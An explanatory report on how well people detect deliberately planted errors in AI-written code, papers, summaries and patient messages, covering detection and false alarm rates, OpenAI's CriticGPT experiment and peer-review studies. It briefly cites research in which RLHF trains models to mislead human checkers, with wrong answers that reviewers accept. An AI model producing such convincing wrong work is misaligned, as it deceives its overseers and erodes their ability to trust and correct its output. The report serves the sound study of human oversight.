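# How often people find planted errors in long AI-written arguments and code

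## What a planted error measures

A planted error is a mistake that researchers deliberately put into a text or program, so they know exactly where it is. They give the altered version to people who do not know where the error is, set a time limit, and count how many find it. The count measures how well people check work they did not write. That ability matters more now that AI systems produce code, reports and long arguments much faster than people can read them carefully, and the work often goes into use because a person approved it.

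In the 1970s, software engineers planted known bugs in programs to estimate how many real ones testers had missed, a practice they called bebugging. They had borrowed the idea from SAGE, an air-defence system that used it to keep its radar operators alert. If testers found 40 of 50 planted bugs and 16 others, the 16 were presumably about 80% of the bugs already in the program. That would mean the program had started with about 20 bugs of its own, and about 4 remained. The estimate holds only if planted bugs are as hard to find as the others.

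### Why researchers plant errors

A natural error is a mistake that the author, human or AI, made without being asked to. When reviewers look for natural errors in a long document, an expert can check whether the mistakes they report are real, but nobody can say how many they missed, so a researcher can't tell how well they did.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, needed two separate procedures for this reason. To measure precision, the share of reported mistakes that are real, they ran an AI checker over published AI research papers and had human experts review 316 of the mistakes it reported. The experts confirmed 263, or 83%. The team couldn't measure recall, the share of all the mistakes present that the checker reports, on those papers because no one had a full list of their mistakes. They instead inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five papers that team members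 had co-authored, and the checker found 60% of them.

Researchers could instead collect natural errors that somebody has already spotted, but these tend to be the easier cases, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, when they compared already-caught errors with bugs they had paid contractors to insert into ChatGPT's code. Planting also lets the experimenter choose the location and type of error. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) wanted to show people AI solutions to the same problem in several formats, each with exactly one mistake at a known step, and natural errors do not come in matched sets like that.

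Planting errors shows how many of them a reviewer finds, but not whether the reviewer's other complaints are justified. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and could measure their recall but not their precision. The papers already had flaws, so a complaint about an unaltered passage could have been wrong or could have identified a real flaw.

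The usual remedy is to mix in items with no planted error and count how often reviewers reject them. This helps, but those items can have real flaws of their own. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of automated code checks on 65 planted defects and 69 control changes meant to be defect-free. Most of the objections to the controls identified real weaknesses. Unless someone has vetted the controls thoroughly, counting their rejections will overstate how often reviewers object to sound work.

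### The basic measures

The *detection rate* is the share of errors that reviewers find. Some authors call it the hit rate or recall. A *miss* is an error that the reviewer accepts as correct, so the detection rate and the miss rate add up to 100%. A *false alarm* is a correct passage, program or answer that the reviewer calls wrong. The false alarm rate is a share of the correct items rather than the flawed ones, so it and the detection rate need not add up to 100%.

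*Locating* an error means pointing to the faulty step or line, not just suspecting that something is wrong. *Verdict accuracy* is how often a judge picks the right answer. The *time budget* is the time that a reviewer has, or takes, for one item. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) allowed people 3 minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and 10 minutes to judge a program. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about 50 minutes per item. Because these times differ so much, readers can infer little about one setting from a detection rate in the other.

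The papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. For Wen and colleagues, the "positive" verdict is "this answer is correct", so a false positive is a wrong answer that people accepted. When they report that people's "false positive rate" went up, they mean that people accepted more wrong answers, not that they raised more false alarms, as the term would suggest to a reader used to medical tests. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, follow the same convention. Litvak uses the phrase for a reported error that is not one. Each paper is internally consistent, but anyone who compares the numbers without translating them will get the comparison backwards.

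### Three different tasks

Experiments on human checking ask people to do one of three things, and results from one do not carry over directly to another.

Finding and naming the error is the most demanding task. The reviewer must say what is wrong, and gets credit only if the answer matches the planted mistake, so guessing rarely succeeds. McAleese and colleagues, for instance, had raters decide whether each written review had caught the particular bug. In the study by Lim and colleagues, people first picked the faulty step and then chose the type of error from five options, three of which were decoys. The solutions averaged about four steps, so a random guess would pick the right step about a quarter of the time, and both the right step and the right type about one time in twenty. The chance is smaller still in a document with hundreds of lines.

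A reviewer who only has to judge an item right or wrong can reject a flawed program for a bad reason and still be credited with a catch. The programming test by Wen and colleagues works this way. A reviewer who guesses by tossing a coin will reject about half the flawed items and half the sound ones, while one who rejects everything will have a perfect detection rate but also reject every sound item. Pure guessing produces equal rejection rates for flawed and sound items, whether those rates are high or low.

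The third task is to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, as in debate, where two people or AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. A guess is right half the time, or 1/m of the time with m answers. The judge does not have to find an error. Knowing something about the subject or finding one side's case weak may be enough.

The meaning of a 60% score depends on what was measured. If reviewers had to find and name errors in long documents, 60% is far above chance. If they had to choose between two answers, it is only slightly better than guessing. If they marked each item right or wrong and 60% is the share of errors they detected, the score can't be interpreted without the false alarm rate.

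Some designs are borderline cases. In the question-answering test by Wen and colleagues, people saw two possible answers but an AI's argument for only one of them, so picking the other answer amounted to rejecting the AI's work.

A reviewer who rejects a flawed document but cannot say why may not have sensed the planted error. Earlier experiments on mammograms had suggested that radiologists who saw an image for half a second could tell that something was abnormal but could point to the spot no better than chance. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, repeated the test with images that each contained at most one mass. Their radiologists clicked on the mass clearly more often than the roughly 4% expected from random clicks. Most of the remaining cases of apparent detection without location had other explanations, such as clicks just outside the mass, normal tissue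 that looked suspicious, and lucky guesses.

### A hundred documents

Suppose reviewers judge 100 documents, of which 20 contain a planted error and 80 are sound. With a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 30%, they catch 12 of the flawed documents, miss 8, and wrongly reject 24 of the sound ones. They reject more sound documents than flawed ones because there are four times as many sound documents.

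The reviewers have therefore flagged 36 documents, of which only 12, a third, are flawed. They have accepted 64, of which 8 are flawed. Accepting only what the reviewers pass thus lowers the share of flawed documents from one in five to one in eight, perhaps a smaller improvement than "60% of errors caught" suggests. If errors were rarer, an even smaller share of the flagged documents would be flawed.

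Some of the 12 catches may be luck. To account for lucky detections, Carrigan and colleagues assumed that a reader who truly detects a mass also knows where it is, and that all other correct detections are guesses. If the reviewers here likewise either notice an error or guess, and they reject 30% of the documents in which they have seen nothing wrong, whether flawed or sound, then they noticed between 8 and 9 of the errors and guessed the other 3 or 4. This model is crude because suspicion comes in degrees.

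Signal detection theory builds on those degrees. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Applied to reviewing, the theory is that every document arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed documents arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors look correct and some sound passages look odd. The reviewer rejects a document when suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. The detection rate therefore depends on both how far apart the two groups are and where the reviewer sets the threshold.

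The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "dee-prime") measures the distance between the groups:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. For the hundred documents, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.30) is −0.52, which gives a d′ of about 0.78. This means the average flawed document looks about three quarters of a standard deviation more suspicious than the average sound one. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed documents from sound ones.

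The table sets these reviewers beside four others who judge the same documents.

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flawed caught (of 20) | Sound rejected (of 80) | Right verdicts (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers above | 60% | 30% | 12 | 24 | 68 | 0.78 |
| Equally able, more suspicious | 80% | 52.5% | 16 | 42 | 54 | 0.78 |
| Rejects 60% at random | 60% | 60% | 12 | 48 | 44 | 0 |
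| Rarely rejects sound work | 60% | 5% | 12 | 4 | 88 | 1.90 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 (by convention) |

Three of the five have the same detection rate, yet they range from useless to rather good. The suspicious reviewer catches four more errors than the first group but also rejects 18 more sound documents, and is no better at telling flawed documents from sound ones. Overall accuracy is no more reliable as a guide. Accepting every document gives 80 correct verdicts out of 100, more than the first group gets, but catches no errors.

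This matters in practice because the two causes call for different remedies. Factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a shift in the threshold, so that remedies for failing perception would not help. The opposite drift can hide as well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had AI models judge recommendations, some with planted errors, and varied how detailed an account of the work came with each one. Detection stayed at 99% or above throughout. Meanwhile the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%. An experimenter who counted only the catches would have seen no change. (Chen and colleagues use "sensitivity" for d′, while in machine learning the word usually means recall, which is one more thing to watch for.)

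*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the same framework for people who oversee AI, to separate how well they can detect errors from how readily they report them. The human studies would be much easier to compare if they reported a false alarm rate with every detection rate.

The index also connects two of the three tasks. Stanislaw and Todorov give a formula that uses d′ to predict how often a reviewer shown a flawed and a sound item side by side would pick out the flawed one. It divides d′ by the square root of 2 and converts the result into a proportion. A d′ of 0.78 gives about 71%. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors with 30% false alarms may therefore have the same underlying ability as a judge who is right in 71% of two-way choices, even though 71% sounds better.

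That conversion assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same spread in each. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption "particularly suspect", and testing it requires graded ratings instead of accept-or-reject verdicts. The assumption probably fits planted errors poorly, because a set that mixes glaring mistakes with nearly invisible ones will make suspicion vary more among the flawed documents than among the sound ones. With only 20 flawed documents, chance alone also leaves the 60% uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

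### What can make an error harder to find

Length is the first of three properties of the material that could change these numbers. When review time is fixed, a longer document leaves less time for each line. It also gives reviewers more chances to raise a false alarm. If objections are independent, a reviewer who wrongly objects to 2% of sound passages will object at least once in about 18% of sound documents with ten passages and about 64% of those with fifty. The false alarm rate therefore depends on whether a researcher counts by passage or by document.

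An argument can also form a tree, in which a claim rests on several subclaims and each of those rests on others, until the pieces are small enough to judge one at a time. A reviewer who has time to follow only one path through the tree may never reach the faulty piece, even if the error would be obvious to anyone who read it.

Adversarial effort is the work or training that goes into making an error hard for a checker to notice. Changing one figure in a table takes very little effort, while rewriting the surrounding text until the wrong figure looks right takes more. Developers can also train an AI system by rewarding it for wrong answers that a checker accepts.

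## Planted bugs in code

Code suits these experiments because reviewers can run it and a second programmer can usually confirm whether a bug is real. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also had a practical reason to study code review, because it trains its models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters overlook bugs, training rewards buggy code. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well such raters find planted bugs and whether an AI critic, a model that writes comments on code, could help them. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the experiment, but its findings about people should stay relevant for longer.

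### How OpenAI planted the bugs

The team started with real ChatGPT answers that were at least half Python code. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and wrote an explanation of each bug as though they had caught it in a review. In the paper's example, a function should return a list of n separate empty lists. The altered version repeats a single list n times, so adding an item to one entry adds it to all of them. The altered line is shorter than the original and runs without an error message.

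To keep the bugs from being too easy, the contractors ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed each bug at least once. This filter was loose, since a bug that the critic catches 70% of the time would still pass about two-thirds of the time, and the team did not strictly enforce it. Even so, it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both the researchers and the critics. It also biased the later comparison somewhat against the AI, because it removed some of the bugs that critics find most easily, and no similar filter was applied for people.

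Tampering can leave traces that reveal a bug, so the team trained AI classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that there were no obvious traces.

The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, look things up in manuals and decline items. They declined only 4%, mostly because the text was not in English or the item was broken. Other contractors then scored the reviews. They saw four reviews of the same code side by side, along with a description of the planted bug, but did not know which reviews came from people and which from models.

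### What the contractors missed

Two AI critics took part: ordinary ChatGPT, instructed to review the code, and CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that the team had trained for the job. Both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Unfortunately, McAleese and colleagues published the catch rates only in a bar chart without printed values, and the human detection rate is the most important number for this report.

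They read the human reviews to see what had gone wrong, and named three causes in order of importance. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments. They sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as how a particular Python library behaves. Some of the bugs were also very hard to spot.

That list leaves out lack of time, probably rightly. The answers in the team's training data averaged between about 310 and 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 30 to 40 lines of code. If the test items were similar in length, a contractor who took the median 50 minutes had more than a minute per line. The experiment cannot distinguish people who stopped looking early from people who kept looking and found nothing.

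The contractors' caution may explain part of the gap. They invented far fewer bugs than the critics did and made fewer trivial complaints. The team also found that reviews that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. The contractors may have had a higher threshold for reporting a problem as well as less ability to see one. The published results can't be used to calculate d′, the signal detection measure that would separate the two, because all the code in both test sets had known bugs and nobody measured how often the contractors would have rejected a sound program.

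McAleese and colleagues present the contractors as a representative sample of the experienced contractors who did this work for ChatGPT, and say that some people could surely have beaten the models. The result is therefore better evidence of how an AI company checked code in 2024 than of what a specialist would have caught.

### Planted and natural bugs compared

The team repeated the comparison on bugs that ChatGPT had produced on its own. These came from answers that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. Human reviews more often covered all the serious problems in this code. These bugs were also less severe on average than the planted ones.

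The AI critics' lead shrank too. On planted bugs, raters preferred the model-written reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time. (These figures are preferences between two reviews, so 50% would mean no difference, and they are not detection rates.)

Both sets of bugs bias the comparison between people and CriticGPT. The natural set favours people because it contains only bugs that a person had already caught, while the planted set favours CriticGPT because it resembles the code the team trained it on. The team also noticed that, through training, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Its advantage over people on everyday code could therefore lie between the two results, but neither set includes natural bugs that nobody had caught.

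McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". The results give some idea of how often raters miss errors. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

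The 24% covers only "flawless" answers that the critic had complained about, so it is not the share of all "flawless" answers with a serious flaw. The 6% seems to come from "flawless" answers in general. The difference therefore reflects both the critic's skill at picking out bad answers and the critique's effect on its reader, who might accept a complaint that isn't justified. The audit does show that paid raters had passed hundreds of answers in which a colleague, once pointed to the problem, saw a serious error.

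### Reviewing with a critic's help

In another part of the experiment, contractors started with a review written by CriticGPT and could edit it freely. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and seldom added their own. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those people wrote alone. The contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing CriticGPT's bad comments.

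OpenAI's public summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), states that people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. This means that when another contractor compared an assisted review with an unassisted one, the contractor preferred the assisted one about 60% of the time. It does not mean that assisted reviewers caught 60% of the bugs, or 60% more bugs. CriticGPT working alone won 63% of its comparisons with the same unassisted reviews, and the margins of error overlap. The reason to keep a person involved is therefore the reduction in invented bugs.

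That reduction matters because, as OpenAI acknowledged, its trainers sometimes make mistakes after seeing an invented bug. In one published example, GPT-4 had written a function that should open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and the function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, but in the same review it overstated how serious several other features of the function were.

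McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between real bugs the model caught and problems it invented, but they could not avoid the trade-off. Their search procedure forced the model to comment on several passages, produced 28 candidate reviews, and chose the one with the best combination of predicted quality and number of comments. Giving more weight to the number of comments made reviews more thorough but also added spurious claims. The team did not know which weight would be best for training a model, because testing each one would have required a full round of training.

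They also showed contractors two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one right and one wrong, and gave them 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. The errors in the wrong solutions were natural rather than planted. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and the AI critic's comments made no significant difference. The team suspected that the comparison was unfair to the critic, because the model had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to such hard problems, while the critic had only one attempt at reviewing it.

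These results all come from single, short snippets of code, with no other files to consult. In the training data, only about one answer in twenty was longer than 550 to 660 tokens. Each planted bug was also in one place, where a reviewer could point to it. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs caused by several distant lines that each look fine on their own. These may well be the most important bugs in a large program, and there is no reason to expect the catch rates for snippets to apply to them.

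### Planted vulnerabilities in human-written code

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, used somewhat longer code and asked the narrower question of why developers overlook a basic kind of security flaw, in which a program fails to check the input that users give it. They wrote a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' vacations. The change touched six methods (named blocks of code that each do one job) in two classes.

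Each of 146 people reviewed one of two versions of a program. One version built a database command by pasting in text from a user. This allows SQL injection, a standard topic in introductions to web security, in which an attacker types text that the database runs as part of the command. The other version let employees buy vacation days but never checked that the number was positive, so an employee who asked for a negative number of days would receive money instead of paying it. Checking the input fixes both flaws. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, a failure in an unusual case, which let the researchers check that people were making an effort.

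At first the reviewers knew only that the study was about improving code review. After they finished, the researchers told them that the study was about security and that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type. Those who missed it could look again.

| Planted error | Reviewers | Found in first review | Found after warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
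| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |
| Ordinary bug | 146 | 76 (52%) | 0 | 70 (48%) |

The paper's text gives 18% for the unchecked quantity, but 14 of 66 is 21%. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The detection rate for the SQL injection was about three times that for the unchecked quantity, which is still a very large difference between two flaws with the same cause and fix, in code of nearly the same length.

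Most people who caught the SQL injection said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. The unchecked quantity has no such recognisable pattern, because the line multiplies a number of days by a price, as it should. A reviewer sees the flaw only by asking what happens when the number of days is negative.

The warning helped people find both flaws, but it helped far more with the familiar one, the SQL injection. On the second look, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it (46%), and 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity found that (13%). Over both rounds, 81% found the SQL injection and 32% the unchecked quantity. Several of those who succeeded only on the second attempt said they had not been thinking about security the first time. One had been "looking mainly for good programming practices". A warning seems to help people who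 weren't thinking about security, but it seems to do little for people who don't know what to look for.

These percentages don't isolate the warning's effect, because Braz and colleagues had no group that looked again without a warning. Some of the later finds might have come from a second reading alone. Three people also said they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but had not been confident that it was a real problem. The warning made them more willing to report it but did not help them notice it.

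The first-round rates may also be too high. To exclude people who had skipped the task, the researchers dropped anyone who entered no remarks in the first review. This rule would also have excluded conscientious reviewers who read all the code and found nothing to say. In addition, the participants were volunteers, and only 194 of the 472 people who opened the welcome page went past it. Reviewers with no interest in the exercise had probably left at that point.

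Participants who reviewed code often, or who habitually thought about vulnerabilities while writing code, were more likely to find the vulnerability in the first review. Years of professional programming and years of Java experience made no significant difference.

An earlier experiment with professional reviewers had similar results. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how researchers hired 30 people to look for security flaws in a content management system, a web application for publishing pages. No reviewer found all seven known vulnerabilities. The reviewers' overall effectiveness was low, varied widely, and did not correlate with experience or education. They knew they were looking for security problems, so inattention to security cannot have been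 the main obstacle.

The reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities in that experiment also tended to report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues saw the same pattern in reviews of ChatGPT's code, where longer lists of complaints contained more of both. Some of the difference between "good" and "bad" reviewers may therefore be in how readily they report problems. It also means that the five years of Python experience in OpenAI's contractor pool is weaker evidence of their ability than one might assume.

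### Whether AI-written bugs are harder to see

People wrote the code used in these security experiments, and AI-written code may be harder to review. Spinellis (2026), a professor of software engineering, gives several reasons in the essay *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, but someone approving an AI's change can accept it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Human errors also come from many sources, such as slips, overload and misunderstood requirements, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the programmer has a fair chance of noticing them. A language model produces likely-looking text, so its faulty code tends to look right. People also often trust automated systems more than they should and check less as a result.

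The argument is plausible, but Spinellis gives no detection rates for it, and OpenAI's experiment does not test it properly. In that experiment, people planted the bugs in AI-written code, so the surrounding code had the AI's fluency but the errors came from a human idea of what a subtle bug looks like. The natural bugs in the same study don't provide a proper test either, because somebody had already caught each of them. A fair test would give people natural AI errors and comparable human ones without telling them which is which, and would find the errors by some means other than human review, such as much more demanding software tests.

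### How AI reviewers do

AI systems now review code too, and their results are a useful comparison. OpenAI later described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical deployment, and built a reviewer that can search the whole codebase and run the code. There was still a trade-off between catching real bugs and raising false alarms, though GPT-5.1-Codex, a coding model, did better than GPT-5 on both.

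For AI reviewers too, missing knowledge can matter more than the subtlety of the code. Zietsman (2026) planted one textbook mistake, such as a loop that stops one step too soon, in each of five short Python functions and had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, review each function five times. Claude caught all five mistakes in every run. Zietsman then planted five bugs that broke industry conventions the functions did not state. Claude caught three of these in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs. It never caught the fifth, in which a function estimated interest rates between two known points with a method that bond markets do not use.

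In another test, none of the four AI reviewers noticed a violation of a rule for recording medical diagnoses. A function for aircraft fuel reserves swapped the required times for jets and piston aircraft, and Claude insisted in all five runs that the swapped values were correct.

Zietsman designed these tiny tests to make a point, and they may be most useful to other experimenters for what went wrong. In an early version, the comments in the code stated the convention, so the reviewer only had to compare the comment with the code. In another, an unused line at the top of a file hinted at the right method. When Zietsman removed it, one reviewer's catches fell from five out of five to two. Small clues like these left in the code could just as easily inflate human detection rates.

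A larger test used errors that nobody had planted. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 patches, or proposed changes, that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct by stricter tests and a further check of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

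Claude Opus 5.5 missed 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. The smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, missed 49% and 51% at high effort. Shen and colleagues call a miss a "false success". Across all 810 reviews, the three models rejected wrong patches 41% of the time and correct ones 9% of the time. Most rejections of wrong patches named the defect that the stricter tests had exposed, so few were lucky guesses. An Opus review cost about 9 cents on average.

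The study's main weakness is its labels, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the reported problem may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. A reviewer who accepted one of those patches was arguably right. The lead author also works for a company whose product uses AI reviewers in this way, though the finding that no setting caught more than 55% of the wrong patches does little to promote it. Shen and colleagues did not have people review the same 90 patches, so their results cannot be used to compare AI reviewers with human ones.

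## Planted flaws in papers, summaries and other written documents

Reviewers can run a program, but they usually have to check a written argument by reading it. The closest human baseline for long arguments comes from scientific journals, which ask outside experts to report a paper's faults before deciding whether to publish it. Three research teams have sent these experts papers with deliberate errors. These studies show how well experts check long technical texts, but not AI-written texts in particular, because people wrote all of the papers.

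### Journal reviewers

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a manuscript, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review*, took a real paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, added eight errors, and sent it to 420 reviewers.

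The largest experiment also used *BMJ* reviewers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, altered three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance. Each report contained nine major and five minor errors, and the reviewers received the reports several months apart. The team published a closer analysis of the errors in 2008.

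| Experiment | Errors planted | Reviews returned | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 | About a third of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major, 5 minor | 418 to 522 for each paper | 2.58 of 9 major errors (29%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major, 5 minor | as above | 2.71 of 9 (30%) |
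| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major, 5 minor | as above | 3.0 of 9 (33%) |

The averages are similar, considering that the papers and errors were different. In Godlee and colleagues' experiment, nobody found more than five of the eight errors, and 16% of the reviewers found none. Reviewers in the training experiment spent just under two hours on a paper on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a survey of research on improving reviews, so lack of time is not an obvious explanation for the missed errors.

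Reviewers found some kinds of error much more easily than others. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) found that reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper named this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of the study. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* recounts that 68% of reviewers of the invented manuscript did not realise that its results failed to support its conclusions. This is worrying because many readers rely on a paper's conclusions without studying its results.

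### Why the counts may be too low

Reviewers want to advise an editor, and a few serious faults may be enough for that. In a later letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer from the experiment by Godlee and colleagues described telling the *BMJ* that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. The experiment would have counted every planted error not on that list as a miss. Schroter and colleagues also acknowledged that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

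This makes the counts a poor measure of how well reviewers judge a paper overall. Among reviewers who received no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had named only 24% of its major errors on average. Rejection was the right verdict, but none of the three experiments included a sound version of the paper, so it is unknown how often reviewers would have rejected a sound one.

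But early stopping can't explain everything. The reviewers who did not recommend rejection had the most reason to keep looking for problems, yet they found fewer errors than the reviewers who recommended it.

Knowing about the experiment could also have changed how hard people looked. Schroter and colleagues told their reviewers the papers were part of a study, and did not pay them. Some reviewers discovered the original articles, and either assumed the papers must be good or guessed that someone had tampered with them and searched harder. Godlee and colleagues did not tell one of their five groups that the paper was part of an experiment, and found no significant differences in performance between the groups.

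The reviewers who took part may have been better than average. Only 48% of the reviewers Schroter and colleagues assessed for the training experiment agreed to join. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors on average, while those who stayed had found 2.67, so the averages for the second and third papers come from a somewhat stronger group.

### Blinding and training

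Godlee and colleagues tested whether reviewers would do better if the journal hid the authors' names or required reviewers to sign their reports. Neither change helped. On average, the groups found between 1.7 and 2.1 of the eight errors added to the paper, and differences that small could be due to chance. Reviewers who did not know the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection, which is a worse result for a paper with that many errors. Their odds of recommending it were about half those of the other reviewers, although that estimate is imprecise.

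Training helped reviewers find about one more major error out of nine, but the gain did not clearly last. Schroter and colleagues assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-teaching package or no training. On the next paper, the untrained group found 2.13 of the nine major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96, and the self-taught group 3.14. Six months after the training, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the team adjusted for scores on the first paper.

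Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group did so. This could reflect better judgement or just a greater readiness to complain, because there is no false alarm rate to check against. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

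### Misleading summaries

OpenAI had tested AI critics on written text two years before its experiment with code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries of longer passages. The language models used in the study are now far out of date.

The passages were stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each summary covered one topic from the passage and was at most a paragraph long. A paid contractor wrote an honest summary, then a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect, and recorded the flaw. Other contractors listed every fault they could find in a summary. They had no time limit but were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Some also saw up to eight critiques from an AI model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

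People found the intended flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with the AI critiques. Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the critiques probably helped, but how much is uncertain. They did not slow people down noticeably.

The contractor who wrote each misleading summary judged whether reviewers had found its flaw and whether their other criticisms were valid. These contractors judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones. Assisted reviewers made more invalid criticisms because they wrote more criticisms overall, but the proportion that were invalid barely changed. The contractors were not ideal judges because they were marking criticisms of their own summaries, and independent judges might have given different figures.

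The contractors' rate of 27% is close to the rates for journal reviewers, but this is probably a coincidence. A journal reviewer faces many errors in a full paper and needs expert knowledge to recognise some of them. The contractors usually had to find one intended flaw in a paragraph, and they had the passage containing the evidence for it. They still missed it about three times in four, which suggests that comparing a summary with its source is harder or more tedious than it sounds. The instruction to read selectively may also explain some of the misses, since people can easily miss a flaw that depends on a part of the passage they skipped.

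The experiment also included AI-written summaries with no planted flaws. People criticised 54% of these when unaided and 78% when given critiques. The critiques therefore prompted more complaints, but these figures are not detection rates.

### AI-drafted messages to patients

Some health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the doctors corrected them before "sending" the replies.

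In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI-drafted replies to patients that contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and at least 13 doctors missed each one. Only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

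Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts without changing anything. Since at least 65% missed each error, a fair number must have edited a draft without correcting the error, which was its most important problem.

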